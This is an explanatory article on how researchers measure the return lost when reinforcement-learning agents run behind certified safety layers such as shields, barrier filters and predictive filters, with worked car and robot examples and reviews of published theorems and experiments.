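# How the performance cost of certified safety layers in reinforcement learning is measured

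## What does a certified safety layer do to a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each time step a program, the agent, observes the state of its environment and picks an action; the environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. Over many episodes the agent adjusts its policy, the rule that turns states into actions, to collect more reward. Nothing in this loop stops the agent from taking a disastrous action while it learns. A certified safety layer is meant to prevent this by sitting between the agent and the environment and letting through only actions that it can prove safe under a stated model of the system. The layer can reduce task performance because it sometimes blocks an action that would have earned a high reward, and researchers in control, robotics and machine learning have tried to measure this loss.

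Performance here usually means the return, the sum of the rewards in an episode:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less, unless γ = 1, when the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

In a simple example, a learning agent drives a car towards a wall. It chooses an acceleration between −8 metres per second squared (full braking) and +2, and it earns more reward the sooner it parks in front of the wall. Driving fast and braking late and hard therefore earns the most reward, but it also leaves the least room for a mistake.

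### Soft constraints and hard guarantees

The simplest way to teach the agent about the wall is to subtract a penalty from the reward after each collision. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) lists several problems with this approach. The designer may specify the reward badly, and even a correct reward does not guarantee that the trained policy is safe, especially in situations unlike those in training.

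A cleaner method keeps safety out of the reward altogether. The environment sends a second signal, the cost, which is often 1 for each unsafe time step and 0 otherwise. The agent then faces a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ cₜ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over episodes, cₜ is the cost at step t, and d is the cost budget. Because the constraint limits only the average, it can allow some collisions. For example, if a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and d is 0.1, a policy that collides in one episode out of ten satisfies the constraint.

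Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a budget for safety violations is unacceptable when a single failure would be a catastrophe. They require the state to stay out of a set of failure states at every time step with probability 1, which amounts to a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with a budget of zero. This is a hard constraint, whereas one that allows some violations is soft. Krasowski and colleagues place a third group of methods between the two, which estimate the probability that an action is safe and so occasionally allow an unsafe one.

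Soft constraints have the advantage of needing no model, because the agent learns from experience what is unsafe. It therefore violates the constraints while it learns, especially at the start. A hard guarantee covers training as well as deployment, but someone has to supply a model of the system. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, warn that the guarantee becomes invalid when the real system departs significantly from that model.

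### The actions a verifier can certify

A state can violate no constraint and still be unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but will whatever the driver does. They therefore distinguish the constraint set, the states that violate nothing now, from the safe set, the states from which the controller can avoid a violation forever. For a car with speed v and maximum braking deceleration b, the boundary of the largest safe set lies at the stopping distance from the wall, v²/(2b). At 20 metres per second and 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres.

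Actions inherit their safety from states. An action is safe if every state it can lead to lies in the safe set, and the layer needs a verifier, a procedure that tries to prove this before the action takes effect. In Krasowski and colleagues' formulation the verifier is a function φ(s, a) that equals 1 if it can prove action a safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The actions with φ = 1 form the certified action set, and it fits inside the others like this:

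A_cert(s) ⊆ A_safe(s) ⊆ A

The verifier may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one. It also certifies an action only if every state the action can reach has at least one certified action. An agent that starts in a state with a certified action will therefore always have one available, so the guarantee lasts.

The gap between A_cert and A_safe exists because verifiers can rarely compute exactly which actions are safe. Instead, they usually compute a region that encloses all the states an action could lead to, and then check whether the whole region is safe. The region can include states the action can't reach, but if it misses one that the action can reach, the proof fails. The model must be conservative too. If the road may be wet and the brakes may deliver only 5 metres per second squared of deceleration, the verifier must assume 5, and the stopping distance at 20 metres per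 second grows from 25 metres to 40. On a dry day the car is safe in those extra 15 metres, but the verifier cannot certify it there.

### Replacement, projection and masking

Suppose that at some moment the certified accelerations range from −8 to −4, and the agent proposes an acceleration of 0. Krasowski and colleagues classify the safety layer's possible responses by what happens to the proposed action.

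Action replacement swaps the rejected action for another:

executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, otherwise ψ(s)

The replacement action ψ(s) does not have to depend on the action the agent proposed. It can be drawn at random from the certified set, or it can be the command of a failsafe controller, which in this example is full braking at −8. If the layer does not have time to compute the whole certified set, the failsafe is the only practical option.

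Action projection picks the certified action nearest to the proposal:

executed action = the â that minimises dist(a, â), subject to φ(s, â) = 1

For the car, that is −4, the mildest braking available. Projection needs a meaningful measure of distance between actions, which discrete actions often lack.

Action masking acts earlier and removes uncertified actions before the agent chooses. With discrete actions the policy's probabilities fall to zero outside the certified set and grow in proportion inside it:

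π_mask(a | s) = φ(s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ π(a′ | s), summed over the certified actions a′

If the pedal has six positions and the policy gives −8, −6 and −4 the probabilities 0.05, 0.05 and 0.10, masking turns these into 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. For continuous actions Krasowski and colleagues proposed a linear rescaling of the full range onto the certified one:

ã = (a − min A) · (max A_cert − min A_cert) / (max A − min A) + min A_cert

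This version of masking requires both ranges to be boxes with the same centre, so the layer discards any certified action outside the box. Masking also requires more work from the verifier than the other two methods do, because the verifier must provide a reasonably large set of certified actions at every step instead of checking a single action.

### Four kinds of layer and the models they need

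Aerospace engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance (RTA) and use it on human pilots as well as on software. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight in which a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was going to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled it up. Safety layers for learning agents work on the same principle but differ in how they establish what is safe.

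Shields come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build a shield from a coarse finite model of the environment and a specification in temporal logic, a language for statements such as "the car never touches the wall". An algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model allows, and computes the states from which the agent can still win. The shield either gives the agent a list of the actions that stay among those states (masking) or overrides a bad choice afterwards (replacement). It doesn't need exact dynamics, but the finite model must include everything the real environment can do, so the shield may block actions that would have been safe. In one example, a water tank holds 100 litres, the inflow is at most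 2 litres per second, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, although the level might not rise at all if the inflow is weak and the outflow strong. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, but only relative to the coarse model. For each blocked action, there is some environment consistent with the model in which the action risks a violation.

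A barrier filter works with continuous dynamics. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set by a function h of the state that is zero or positive inside it. The filter solves a small optimisation problem at each step:

minimise ½‖u − u_agent‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The state is x, the action is u, and ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action. The function α increases and passes through zero, so h may fall quickly far from the boundary, more slowly near it, and not at all on it. For the car, h can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. Distance alone would not work, because its rate of change depends on the speed and not directly on the pedal. With α(h) = k·h, the condition becomes u ≤ b(kh/v − 1), where v is the speed and b is the maximum braking. At 45 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, h is 20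 metres. With a gain k of 0.5 per second, the car then has to brake at 4 metres per second squared or more, which gives the certified range of −8 to −4. With a gain of 2, it does not have to brake yet. Both gains are safe, so the choice between them is about performance. The filter works by projection and requires a model in which the action enters linearly. It also requires a valid h, which is often the hard part. When the brakes are weak, the set that h describes has to be smaller.

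A predictive safety filter replaces the formula for h with a plan. It accepts the proposed action only if it can find a sequence of further actions that keeps the system within its constraints and ends, after a fixed number of steps, in a terminal set known to be safe. If it finds none, it looks for the nearest action that has such a plan, and if that fails too, it carries out the rest of the last good plan. For the car, the terminal set can be the states in which it is stopped. The filter needs a model accurate enough to plan with, a terminal set and a controller that keeps the system there. It tends to need less computation in advance and more at run time than other filters, according to *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024). If the plan is too short, the filter can also reject safe actions. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared takes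 2.5 seconds to stop from 20 metres per second, so a filter that plans only 1.5 seconds ahead cannot certify any speed above 12 metres per second, even if the wall is a kilometre away.

A robust formulation requires the policy or the filter to work for every model, or every disturbance, in a given set, such as brakes that deliver anything from 5 to 8, rather than assuming that one model is right. It adds to the other designs more than it competes with them. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, studied how perturbations of the system's dynamics affect barrier functions. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' predictive filter plans with a nominal model plus a bounded set of errors, so it steers a whole tube of possible trajectories into the terminal set. The designer has to know the bounds, because a bound that is too small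 voids the guarantee and one that is too large makes the layer overly conservative. If disturbances are unbounded, a hard guarantee is generally impossible. Data from the running system can narrow the bounds.

### Where return goes missing

Some of the loss comes from blocking unsafe routes to higher return. For example, the fastest way to stop at a wall is to hit it, and if the reward does not penalize this, an agent without a safety layer may collect more return than any safe agent could. A least-restrictive filter blocks only these unsafe routes, because it intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the largest safe set. Oh and colleagues proved that training with such a filter does not, in the long run, reduce return below that of the best policy that is always safe.

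Real layers are more cautious than that, because wet-road assumptions, low barrier gains and short plans all stop the car from doing things that would have been safe. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies another source of needless caution in filters that rely on a fixed backup manoeuvre. These filters test whether the backup would succeed, but the agent's own plan may be safe without it. Suppose the agent plans to turn the car into a side road just before the wall. At some point the car is too close to brake in a straight line. Model predictive shielding tests one more step of the agent's policy followed by full braking, so it rejects the turn. A related method called gatekeeper also tries later switching times, finds that braking after the turn is safe, and doesn't intervene. The paper compares such methods by their filter-inactive sets, the states in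 which the filter changes nothing, and shows that the set for model predictive shielding always lies within the one for gatekeeper.

A safety layer can also impair learning. When it overrides the agent, the environment responds to a different action from the one the agent proposed, so the agent may credit coasting with the results of braking. Projection moves every rejected proposal to the edge of the certified set, so the agent tries actions there far more often than those in the interior. Random replacement spreads the attempts more evenly but makes less use of what the agent has already learned. A mask that leaves only one or two certified actions gives the agent almost nothing to explore. An agent behind a filter may also learn faster because none of its training episodes end in crashes, but it can come to depend on the filter and drive badly without it.

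The last loss is oscillation, or chattering, which typically appears when the agent's policy doesn't account for the filter. The agent accelerates towards the wall, the filter brakes until the danger passes, and the agent accelerates again at the next step. Although the filter makes each correction as small as it can, the car lurches to the parking bay and arrives later than it would have with one smooth stop.

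## Return lost compared with what, and is any loss unavoidable?

Researchers measure a filtered agent's return by running the trained agent behind its safety layer for a number of episodes and taking the average. To calculate a loss, they need another return for comparison, usually from a second agent trained without the layer. The size and even the sign of the loss then depend on how well the second agent happened to learn.

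### Four returns and three gaps

It is clearer to start from the returns that policies could reach in principle. Let J be the expected return of a policy. Four values of J matter:

- J_free, the highest J of any policy, safe or not
- J_safe, the highest J of any policy that takes only truly safe actions
- J_cert, the highest J of any policy that takes only certified actions
- J_learned, the J of the agent that training actually produced, with its layer running

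The differences between neighbours in this list add up to the whole loss:

J_free − J_learned = (J_free − J_safe) + (J_safe − J_cert) + (J_cert − J_learned)

The sum is exact because J_safe and J_cert cancel. None of the gaps can be negative. A_cert lies within A_safe, which lies within A, so each maximum is taken over a subset of the policies used for the one above it. The trained agent with its layer is also a certified policy, so it can't do better than the best certified policy.

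The gap between J_free and J_safe is the return lost to the safety constraint itself, so no improvement to the safety layer can remove it. The gap between J_safe and J_cert is the return lost because the layer is conservative, and a more precise verifier or a better model could reduce it. The gap between J_cert and J_learned is the return lost in learning, which depends on the training algorithm, the training time and how the layer interferes with learning.

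Suppose a delivery robot can cross a loading bay for a return of 10, but a lorry will sooner or later hit it there. A narrow passage is in fact safe and gives a return of 8, but the verifier has to allow for slipping wheels and cannot prove that the robot will clear the walls. The only route it can certify goes round the building and gives 6. The trained agent follows this route with small errors and averages 5.5. The safety constraint reduces the return by 2 (from 10 to 8), the verifier's caution by another 2 (from 8 to 6) and imperfect learning by 0.5 (from 6 to 5.5), so the true loss is 4.5.

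The researchers do not know that 10 is possible. They train another agent without the layer, and if it reaches 7, they report a loss of 1.5. If it reaches only 5, they report that the safety layer raised the return by 0.5. Both figures are correct as comparisons between two trained agents, but the true loss is 4.5 either way. If J_base is the return of the unfiltered agent, then:

reported loss = J_base − J_learned = true loss − (J_free − J_base)

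Comparing a filtered agent with an unfiltered one gives the figure the researchers want minus the unfiltered agent's learning loss. The filtered agent therefore earns a higher return whenever that loss is larger than the filtered agent's three gaps combined.

The filtered agent is most likely to lead early in training, while crashes still cut many of the unfiltered agent's episodes short. In the example, the filtered agent might lead by 5 to 3 after a short training run, but once both agents have trained long enough to approach their limits, the unfiltered one will score near 10 and the filtered one near 6. Whether the layer appears to raise or lower return can therefore depend on how long the agents train.

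The return lost to the constraint also depends on the reward. If the designer subtracts 3 for being hit by a lorry, and the loading bay now returns 7 on average, the best unconstrained policy uses the narrow passage. J_free drops to 8 and the loss disappears, although the layer has not changed. Some tasks have almost no such loss to begin with. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, tested a pendulum and a quadrotor that had to settle at a balance point in the middle of the safe set, so the best action was usually safe anyway. In their navigation task, the shortest path to the goal ran close to obstacles, and the agent had to work at the edge of what was safe.

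### What it takes to measure each gap

Of the four returns, only J_learned comes directly from running an agent. The other three are maxima over all possible policies, and calculating each gap requires at least one of them.

| Gap | In the example | What a measurement needs |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the constraint | 2 | The best policy without any layer, and the best policy within the largest truly safe set |
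| Price of caution | 2 | The best policy within the largest truly safe set, and the best policy behind the actual layer |
| Learning loss | 0.5 | The best policy behind the actual layer, and the trained agent |

In a small problem with a finite number of states and known transition probabilities, a researcher can compute all three maxima by dynamic programming, which works out the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. The researcher runs the computation with all actions, then with only the safe ones, then with only the certified ones. This soon becomes impossible for robots. Oh and colleagues estimate that dynamic programming can find the largest safe set in up to about six continuous state dimensions, but their simulated robots give the agent 40 or more measurements at every step.

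In larger problems, researchers can estimate the maximum return only by training agents and keeping the best result, which gives a lower bound. If the best agent trained behind the robot's layer earns 5.7, the learning loss appears to be 0.2 instead of 0.5, and the loss from caution 2.3 instead of 2. This error shifts loss from learning to caution but doesn't change the total. Underestimating J_free is worse because it makes the total too small.

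Changes in a gap are much easier to measure than the gap itself. If two training methods use the same safety layer, they share J_cert, so any difference in their returns is a difference in learning loss. If two layers of different strictness are used on the same task, they share J_free and J_safe, so the difference in returns comes from caution and from the stricter layer's effect on learning.

### What a perfect filter guarantees

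The theorem of Oh and colleagues concerns the least-restrictive filter, which they call perfect. In terms of the three gaps, such a filter has no price of caution, and the learning loss behind it can vanish with enough training. Write f(s, a) for the action that the filter executes when the agent proposes a in state s. For every state in the largest safe set, the filter must satisfy two conditions:

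1. f(s, a) is in A_safe(s), whatever the agent proposes
2. f(s, a) = a whenever a is in A_safe(s)

The theorem holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes for an unsafe proposal. For the car in front of the wall, the filter could brake as gently as safety allows or as hard as possible.

We can then treat the filter as part of the environment. In this filtered decision problem, the agent may propose any action a, but the reward is r(s, f(s, a)) and the next state follows from f(s, a). In the car example, the pedal sometimes does less than expected. The agent needs no information about the filter and no special algorithm.

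Oh and colleagues prove that the agent stays safe throughout training and that an algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems of this type is also guaranteed to converge on the filtered problem. They also prove that the best policy in the filtered problem, run through the same filter, earns as much as the best safe policy in the original one. The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and stays the same, that every training episode starts inside the largest safe set, and that the dynamics and the reward function do not change over time. It also requires bounded rewards, a discount factor γ below 1, and mathematically well-behaved sets and functions.

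Safety follows directly from condition 1. Convergence carries over because the filtered problem is again an ordinary decision problem with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards. The proof of optimality compares two update rules. Each takes an estimate V of how much return the agent can collect from every state and improves it by looking one step ahead:

(T_filtered V)(s) = sup over a in A of { r(s, f(s, a)) + γE[V(s′)] }

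(T_safe V)(s) = sup over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] }

Here "sup" means the highest value the expression can reach or approach, and s′ is the next state. By condition 2 the agent can execute any safe action by proposing it, and by condition 1 the filter never executes anything else. Both rules therefore take the sup over the same set of executed actions and give the same result. Each application also multiplies the error in V by at most γ, so repeated application converges to a single answer, and the two problems have the same optimal values. A policy gets the same return in the filtered problem as the policy and filter get together in the original, because the executed actions are the same. If training gets within ε of the optimum in the filtered problem, the agent with its filter is therefore within ε of the best safe policy.

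In the example, the delivery robot with a perfect filter could learn to use the narrow passage and earn 8, but not 10. Oh and colleagues' claim that filtering does not degrade performance is relative to J_safe, so the constraint itself still lowers return by the same amount. Their result is also asymptotic. It gives no bound on the learning loss after any finite number of steps, and they leave the speed of convergence to future work. The convergence proofs they build on cover methods such as Q-learning with a table of values. Markgraf and colleagues note of their own equivalence theorem that algorithms rarely find the optimal policy when states and actions are continuous.

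The argument about the two update rules also works for cautious filters. If A_safe is replaced with a certified set that is never empty, the same steps show that the filtered optimum equals J_cert. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contains a similar theorem. If a learning algorithm converges to the policy with the highest reward, then with a safety monitor it converges to the safe policy with the highest reward. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has a related guarantee for constraints that allow a small probability of failure. An optimal policy with its shield translates into a solution to the original constrained problem, which is exact if the shield's risk bounds are exact and approximate if they are close.

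Oh and colleagues present their result as the first proof that filtering loses no return asymptotically. They argue that earlier work on monitors and safeguards did not characterise the largest safe set, and so could not establish optimality for the original safety problem. That distinction is fair, but the new part of the result concerns a perfect filter, for which J_safe − J_cert is zero by definition. The proof does not determine how large this gap is for filters that engineers can build, and in the example it is 2 out of 4.5. Oh and colleagues recommend a "sufficiently permissive" filter for practical use, but do not say how permissive it must be.

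### The nearest safe action is not always the best one

Oh and colleagues call it a common misconception that filtering limits how well an agent can perform. One of the works they cite for this view, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020), concerns agents whose learning algorithm ignores the filter.

In Q-learning, the agent estimates a value Q(s, a), the return it can expect after taking action a in state s, and picks the action with the highest estimate. If that action is unsafe, a projection filter substitutes the nearest safe one. For example, a robot heading straight for a pillar can clear it by steering at least 20 degrees left or at least 30 degrees right, and the goal lies to the right. The agent's estimates are 10 for going straight, 5 for 20 degrees left and 8 for 30 degrees right. The estimate of 10 is untested because the filter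 blocks that action. The agent proposes going straight, the filter steers 20 degrees left, and the robot earns 5 when it could have earned 8 by steering right.

Gros and colleagues' remedy is to pick the safe action with the highest estimate, which here is 30 degrees right. They prove that this gives the optimal safe policy if the estimates are correct for safe actions. The agent in Oh and colleagues' filtered problem makes the same choice, but it records results under the action it proposed, so it learns that proposing to go straight on earns 5 and proposing 30 degrees right earns 8. In a sense it credits the wrong action, but the credit is correct as long as the same filter stays in place. The two papers are consistent because their agents learn different things from the same filter. The theorem does not cover an agent that trained without the filter and has it added only at deployment.

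Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly in the direction that raises return, have a similar problem. Gros and colleagues show that if the algorithm evaluates the executed action but adjusts the proposed one, it needs a correction matrix M:

∇J = E[∇π · M · ∇A]

Here ∇π describes how the proposed action changes with the policy's parameters, and ∇A describes how the expected return changes with the executed action. When a proposal lies beyond a flat boundary of the safe set, M removes the part of the adjustment perpendicular to the boundary, because moving the proposal in that direction does not change the executed action. Without M, the estimated gradient is in general biased, so the agent may settle on a worse policy.

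Gros and colleagues show that a loss can occur and how to avoid it, but they do not measure its size, which they call "arguably problem-dependent, and not investigated here". Their simulation of a two-dimensional system that must stay inside a circle shows performance improving with the corrected method, but it includes no uncorrected run for comparison.

### Losing return behind an unchanged filter

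Markgraf and colleagues come closer to measuring the learning loss, because they keep the filter fixed and change only how the agent learns. One version treats the projection as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do. The other makes it the last layer of the policy, and the algorithm computes gradients through it. They prove that both versions have the same optimal value, so if one earns less return than the other after training, neither the constraint nor the verifier's caution can explain the difference.

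Both suffer from a problem called action aliasing, in which projection sends many unsafe proposals to the same safe action. In the car example, with certified accelerations from −8 to −4 metres per second squared, proposals of −3, 0 and +2 all lead to −4 and earn the same return. If the best choice is −6, an agent that proposes 0 should brake harder, but small changes to its proposal don't affect its return, so it gets no signal to do so.

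When the filter is part of the environment, aliasing affects the critic, the part of the algorithm that estimates how much return each action will bring. A perfect critic would give the same value to all unsafe proposals that lead to the same action, leaving no slope between them. An imperfect critic's errors can, by chance, restore a slope in the right direction. When the filter is part of the policy, the gradient always loses its component towards the safe set, however accurate the critic is.

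The experiments cover the pendulum, the quadrotor, the navigation task and building energy management, with seven training runs per setting. With A2C, which samples actions from a learned distribution and estimates the values of states but not of actions, putting the filter in the environment or in the policy produced the same results, as the theory predicts. With TD3, which learns a single action for each state, the results were close on the pendulum, but putting the filter in the environment was clearly better on the other three tasks. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged.

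Much of this loss was recoverable. Markgraf and colleagues added a term to the training objective that penalises the distance between the proposed action and the executed one, which gives the agent a gradient back towards the safe set. For TD3 with the filter in the policy, this improved the return on all four tasks. The best variant then matched or beat the version with the filter in the environment, even when that version also used a penalty, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Penalising the reward is risky because it changes what the agent is trying to maximise. A large reward penalty made the pendulum results considerably worse when the filter was in the environment, and for A2C on the navigation task every one of these remedies slightly lowered the return.

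So a filter can reduce what an agent learns even though it leaves the optimum unchanged. Oh and colleagues' theorem is compatible with this because it applies only to an agent that gets arbitrarily close to the optimum.

### Shields that stay as they are

In the other work, *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), Anderson, Verma and colleagues object to shields that a designer computes before training and never changes. Such a shield does not adapt to what the agent has learned, and they argue that it can restrict exploration unnecessarily and limit performance.

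The Revel method pairs a neural network with a simpler controller that a verifier can check. The proof of the controller's safety yields an invariant, a set of states that the controller never leaves, even in the worst case the environment model allows. Revel allows the network's action if every state it could lead to is in the invariant. Otherwise the simple controller acts. Revel periodically trains a new simple controller to imitate the network as closely as a safety proof permits, and computes a new invariant for it. As the network improves, the new invariants extend to states that the original proof did not cover.

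Anderson and colleagues compared Revel, which updates its shield during training, with a version that kept its original shield, on ten control problems. Revel performed better on four of them, and the difference was very large on two of these, a road with noisy dynamics and a car that has to climb out of a valley. In a cruise-control task, where the agent should follow another car as closely as possible, the Revel agent closed the gap faster and braked later than the agent with the fixed shield, still without a crash. Updating the shield took a lot of computing, using an average of 87 percent of Revel's training time on the eight problems with harder safety proofs.

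This is good evidence that a shield can reduce return, but it does not contradict the theorem. A shield built around one initial controller is far from perfect, because it certifies only states from which that controller is provably safe. Replacing the shield raises J_cert and leaves J_safe unchanged. The experiment therefore shows the loss from excess caution together with any effect the extra interventions have on learning, and its design does not separate the two. On the other six problems the updated shield did not outperform the fixed one, so the loss isn't always noticeable.

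Anderson and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect a learning loss. They derive an upper limit on regret, which is the average shortfall of Revel's successive shields compared with the best policy of the same simple form. The limit grows with the probability that the shield intervenes. They explain that when the simple controller acts, the action doesn't depend on the network, so the network learns nothing useful from it. Because this is only an upper limit, it does not prove that frequent intervention must reduce return. It also applies to Revel's gradient estimates, which treat the network and shield together as if they were the network alone. An agent trained with the shield as part of its environment can still learn that certain proposals lead to poor results.

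On seven of the same ten problems, Revel matched or beat DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm that had no hard safety guarantee and discouraged violations only through a penalty in its reward. On the car-racing problem, Revel was significantly better, while DDPG committed almost 5,000 violations per run. DDPG could have chosen every action that Revel took, so the difference must come from how well DDPG learned or from the penalties it received.

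### The test in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem on two tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark suite of simulated robots. They used its Car robot, which steers by driving two wheels separately. In Goal, the robot earns reward for getting closer to a target and a bonus for reaching it, and it must not touch any of four pillars or cross a square wall. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle and again must not cross a wall. The layouts were fixed, and only the robot's starting position varied. They trained each method five times with different random seeds, for 100,000 steps per run on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

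Oh and colleagues could not build the perfect filter, so they approximated it in two ways. Both use a fallback policy trained to avoid violations and an estimate of how safe each state is. The value-based filter allows an action if this estimate is high enough. The rollout-based filter simulates the action followed by the fallback policy for up to 100 steps, and allows the action if the robot nearly stops without a violation. Because a stationary robot is safe in these tasks, the rollout-based filter has a real guarantee, while the value-based filter relies on a neural network's estimate being right.

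The agents for both filters learned with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used algorithm for continuous actions. One baseline was SAC without a filter, in episodes that ended at the first violation. The other was constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a well-known algorithm for constrained Markov decision processes.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in any run. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than either baseline. On both tasks, the filtered agents finished with at least as much return as the baselines. On Goal, the two filters gave nearly identical results. CPO was far behind at 100,000 steps but caught up when Oh and colleagues trained it to convergence. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and ended with a significantly higher return than plain SAC and the agent with the value-based filter. CPO earned almost no return on Circle within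 150,000 steps and reached the level of plain SAC after much longer training.

In the Circle result, plain SAC is a real example of the unfiltered agent that reaches only 5. It could have driven exactly as the filtered agent did, since nothing blocked its actions. Its return levelled off, and Oh and colleagues count it as converged, but a completely safe policy could earn more. A flat learning curve is therefore poor evidence that an agent has reached J_free. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter helped by steering the agent away from the wall, where trying to go faster would often have taken it, so more of its experience came from useful driving. On Goal, many direct paths were already safe, so the filter helped less.

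The cleanest comparison in the experiment, between SAC with and without a filter, shows that a filter with a guarantee need not make an agent worse than a common unfiltered baseline after the same number of training steps. The comparison with CPO is harder to interpret. CPO is a different algorithm that learns more slowly, and its networks had two layers of 64 units while SAC's had two of 256, although Oh and colleagues describe model capacity as identical across methods. They also tried several thresholds for the value-based filter and kept the one with the highest return and fewest violations, but ran CPO as released.

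The count of training steps leaves out those used to train the filter. Its fallback policy took two million steps, 20 times as many as the agent was allowed for Goal and about 13 times as many as for Circle. As Oh and colleagues point out, one filter can serve many tasks, so it would be unfair to count all of those steps against one agent. But anyone who claims that filtering makes learning faster should state which steps they are counting.

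The experiment cannot measure any of the three gaps. No one knows J_safe or J_cert for these tasks, so the filters' caution may have reduced return without this showing, because the baselines had learning losses of their own. The tests also took place in simulation, where a filter can predict the robot's motion far more accurately than on real hardware and so needs a smaller margin. Neither baseline was trained to reach J_free. CPO had a cost budget, and plain SAC lost all future reward at its first violation, so it also learned to avoid violations. An unconstrained baseline would have kept collecting reward after crossing the wall.

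Even that baseline might have shown little, because unsafe behavior rarely earns more reward in these two tasks. The target circle lies inside the wall, so a perfect lap never crosses the wall, and on Goal the shortest path often misses the pillars. The constraint therefore probably reduces return only slightly in both. If part of the circle lay outside the wall, the filtered agent would have to leave the highest-reward path on every lap, and more training could not recover the lost reward.

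## What do intervention rates, violation counts and success rates tell us?

The three gaps are hard to measure outside small problems, so researchers usually report return along with other numbers they can measure directly in a test run. In the formulas below, a test has n episodes of K steps each, with Δt seconds between steps. At step k, the agent proposes action aₖ and the layer executes action eₖ. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

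| Number | Formula |
|---|---|
| Violation count | Σ 1[the system violates a constraint at step k] |
| Violation probability | episodes with at least one violation / n |
| Intervention rate | Σ 1[eₖ ≠ aₖ] / K |
| Size of correction | Σ ‖aₖ − eₖ‖² |
| Success rate | episodes in which the agent completes the task / n |
| Time to completion | average time to the goal over the successful episodes |
| Input-change norm | √( Σ ‖(eₖ − eₖ₋₁)/Δt‖² ) |
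| Infeasible share | Σ 1[the filter finds no feasible action at step k] / K |

A violation count depends on what happens after the first violation. If a crash ends the episode, the count can't exceed one per episode, but a drone that leaves its permitted area and keeps flying can add a violation at every step it stays outside. The count also doesn't measure severity, so a drone one centimetre outside the area scores the same as one a metre outside. Violation probability, the chance that an episode contains at least one violation, doesn't depend on what happens after the first violation, but it doesn't measure severity either. It also means little without the episode length, because a longer episode gives the agent more chances to fail.

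Both numbers also measure the agent and the layer together. In a study of training with safety filters by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, simulated drones trained without a filter or a penalty violated a constraint on 82.8 percent of training steps. When a predictive filter was added for the test flights, these agents had no violations, and neither did the agents that had trained with the filter. Without the filter, all the agents violated constraints. Zero violations with a filter are therefore no evidence that the agent itself has learned to be safe.

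### An agent that stands still

Suppose the car from the earlier example is parked 45 metres from the wall, and the agent proposes zero acceleration at every step. The verifier certifies the action each time because the car stays in the same safe position. The agent has no violations, interventions, corrections, changes of input or infeasible steps, but its success rate is zero and its time to completion is undefined.

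The same argument applies to any system that starts in a state where it can safely remain, such as a hovering drone, but not a car in the fast lane of a motorway. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly conservative safety function can produce an agent that stands at the side of the road forever. A low intervention rate can mean that the agent is skilled or that it barely moves, and we need its return or success rate to tell which.

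### Rare large corrections and frequent small ones

Two agents each drive the car for 100 steps of 0.1 seconds. Agent A usually drives well, but on two steps it proposes an acceleration 6 metres per second squared above the certified maximum. Agent B exceeds the maximum by only 0.3 metres per second squared, but does so on 60 steps. The layer projects each rejected proposal onto the nearest certified action.

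| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | 2% | 60% |
| Sum of corrections | 12 | 18 |
| Sum of squared corrections | 72 | 5.4 |
| Largest correction | 6 | 0.3 |

Agent A is better on the first two measures and agent B on the last two. Squaring the corrections before adding them up is enough to reverse the ranking, because it gives far more weight to large ones.

The four numbers are not enough to tell which agent loses more return, because that also depends on the reward. All the corrections here reduce acceleration, so the layer reduces agent A's speed by a total of 1.2 metres per second and agent B's by 1.8. Agent B probably loses more return if the reward depends only on arrival time, but agent A may lose more if the reward also penalises hard braking.

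Corrections are harder to add up when actions have several components, because a change of 1 radian in steering is drastic while a change of 1 metre per second squared in acceleration is mild. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) weights the components with a matrix, so the measured size of a correction depends on the matrix chosen.

They also point out that the smallest correction now can make larger ones necessary later. The standard predictive filter minimises only the correction at the current step, so it may let the system come very close to a boundary and then has to correct hard. Their version minimises the corrections over the next M steps:

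minimise Σ w(j) · ‖π(xⱼ) − uⱼ‖², for j = 0 to M − 1

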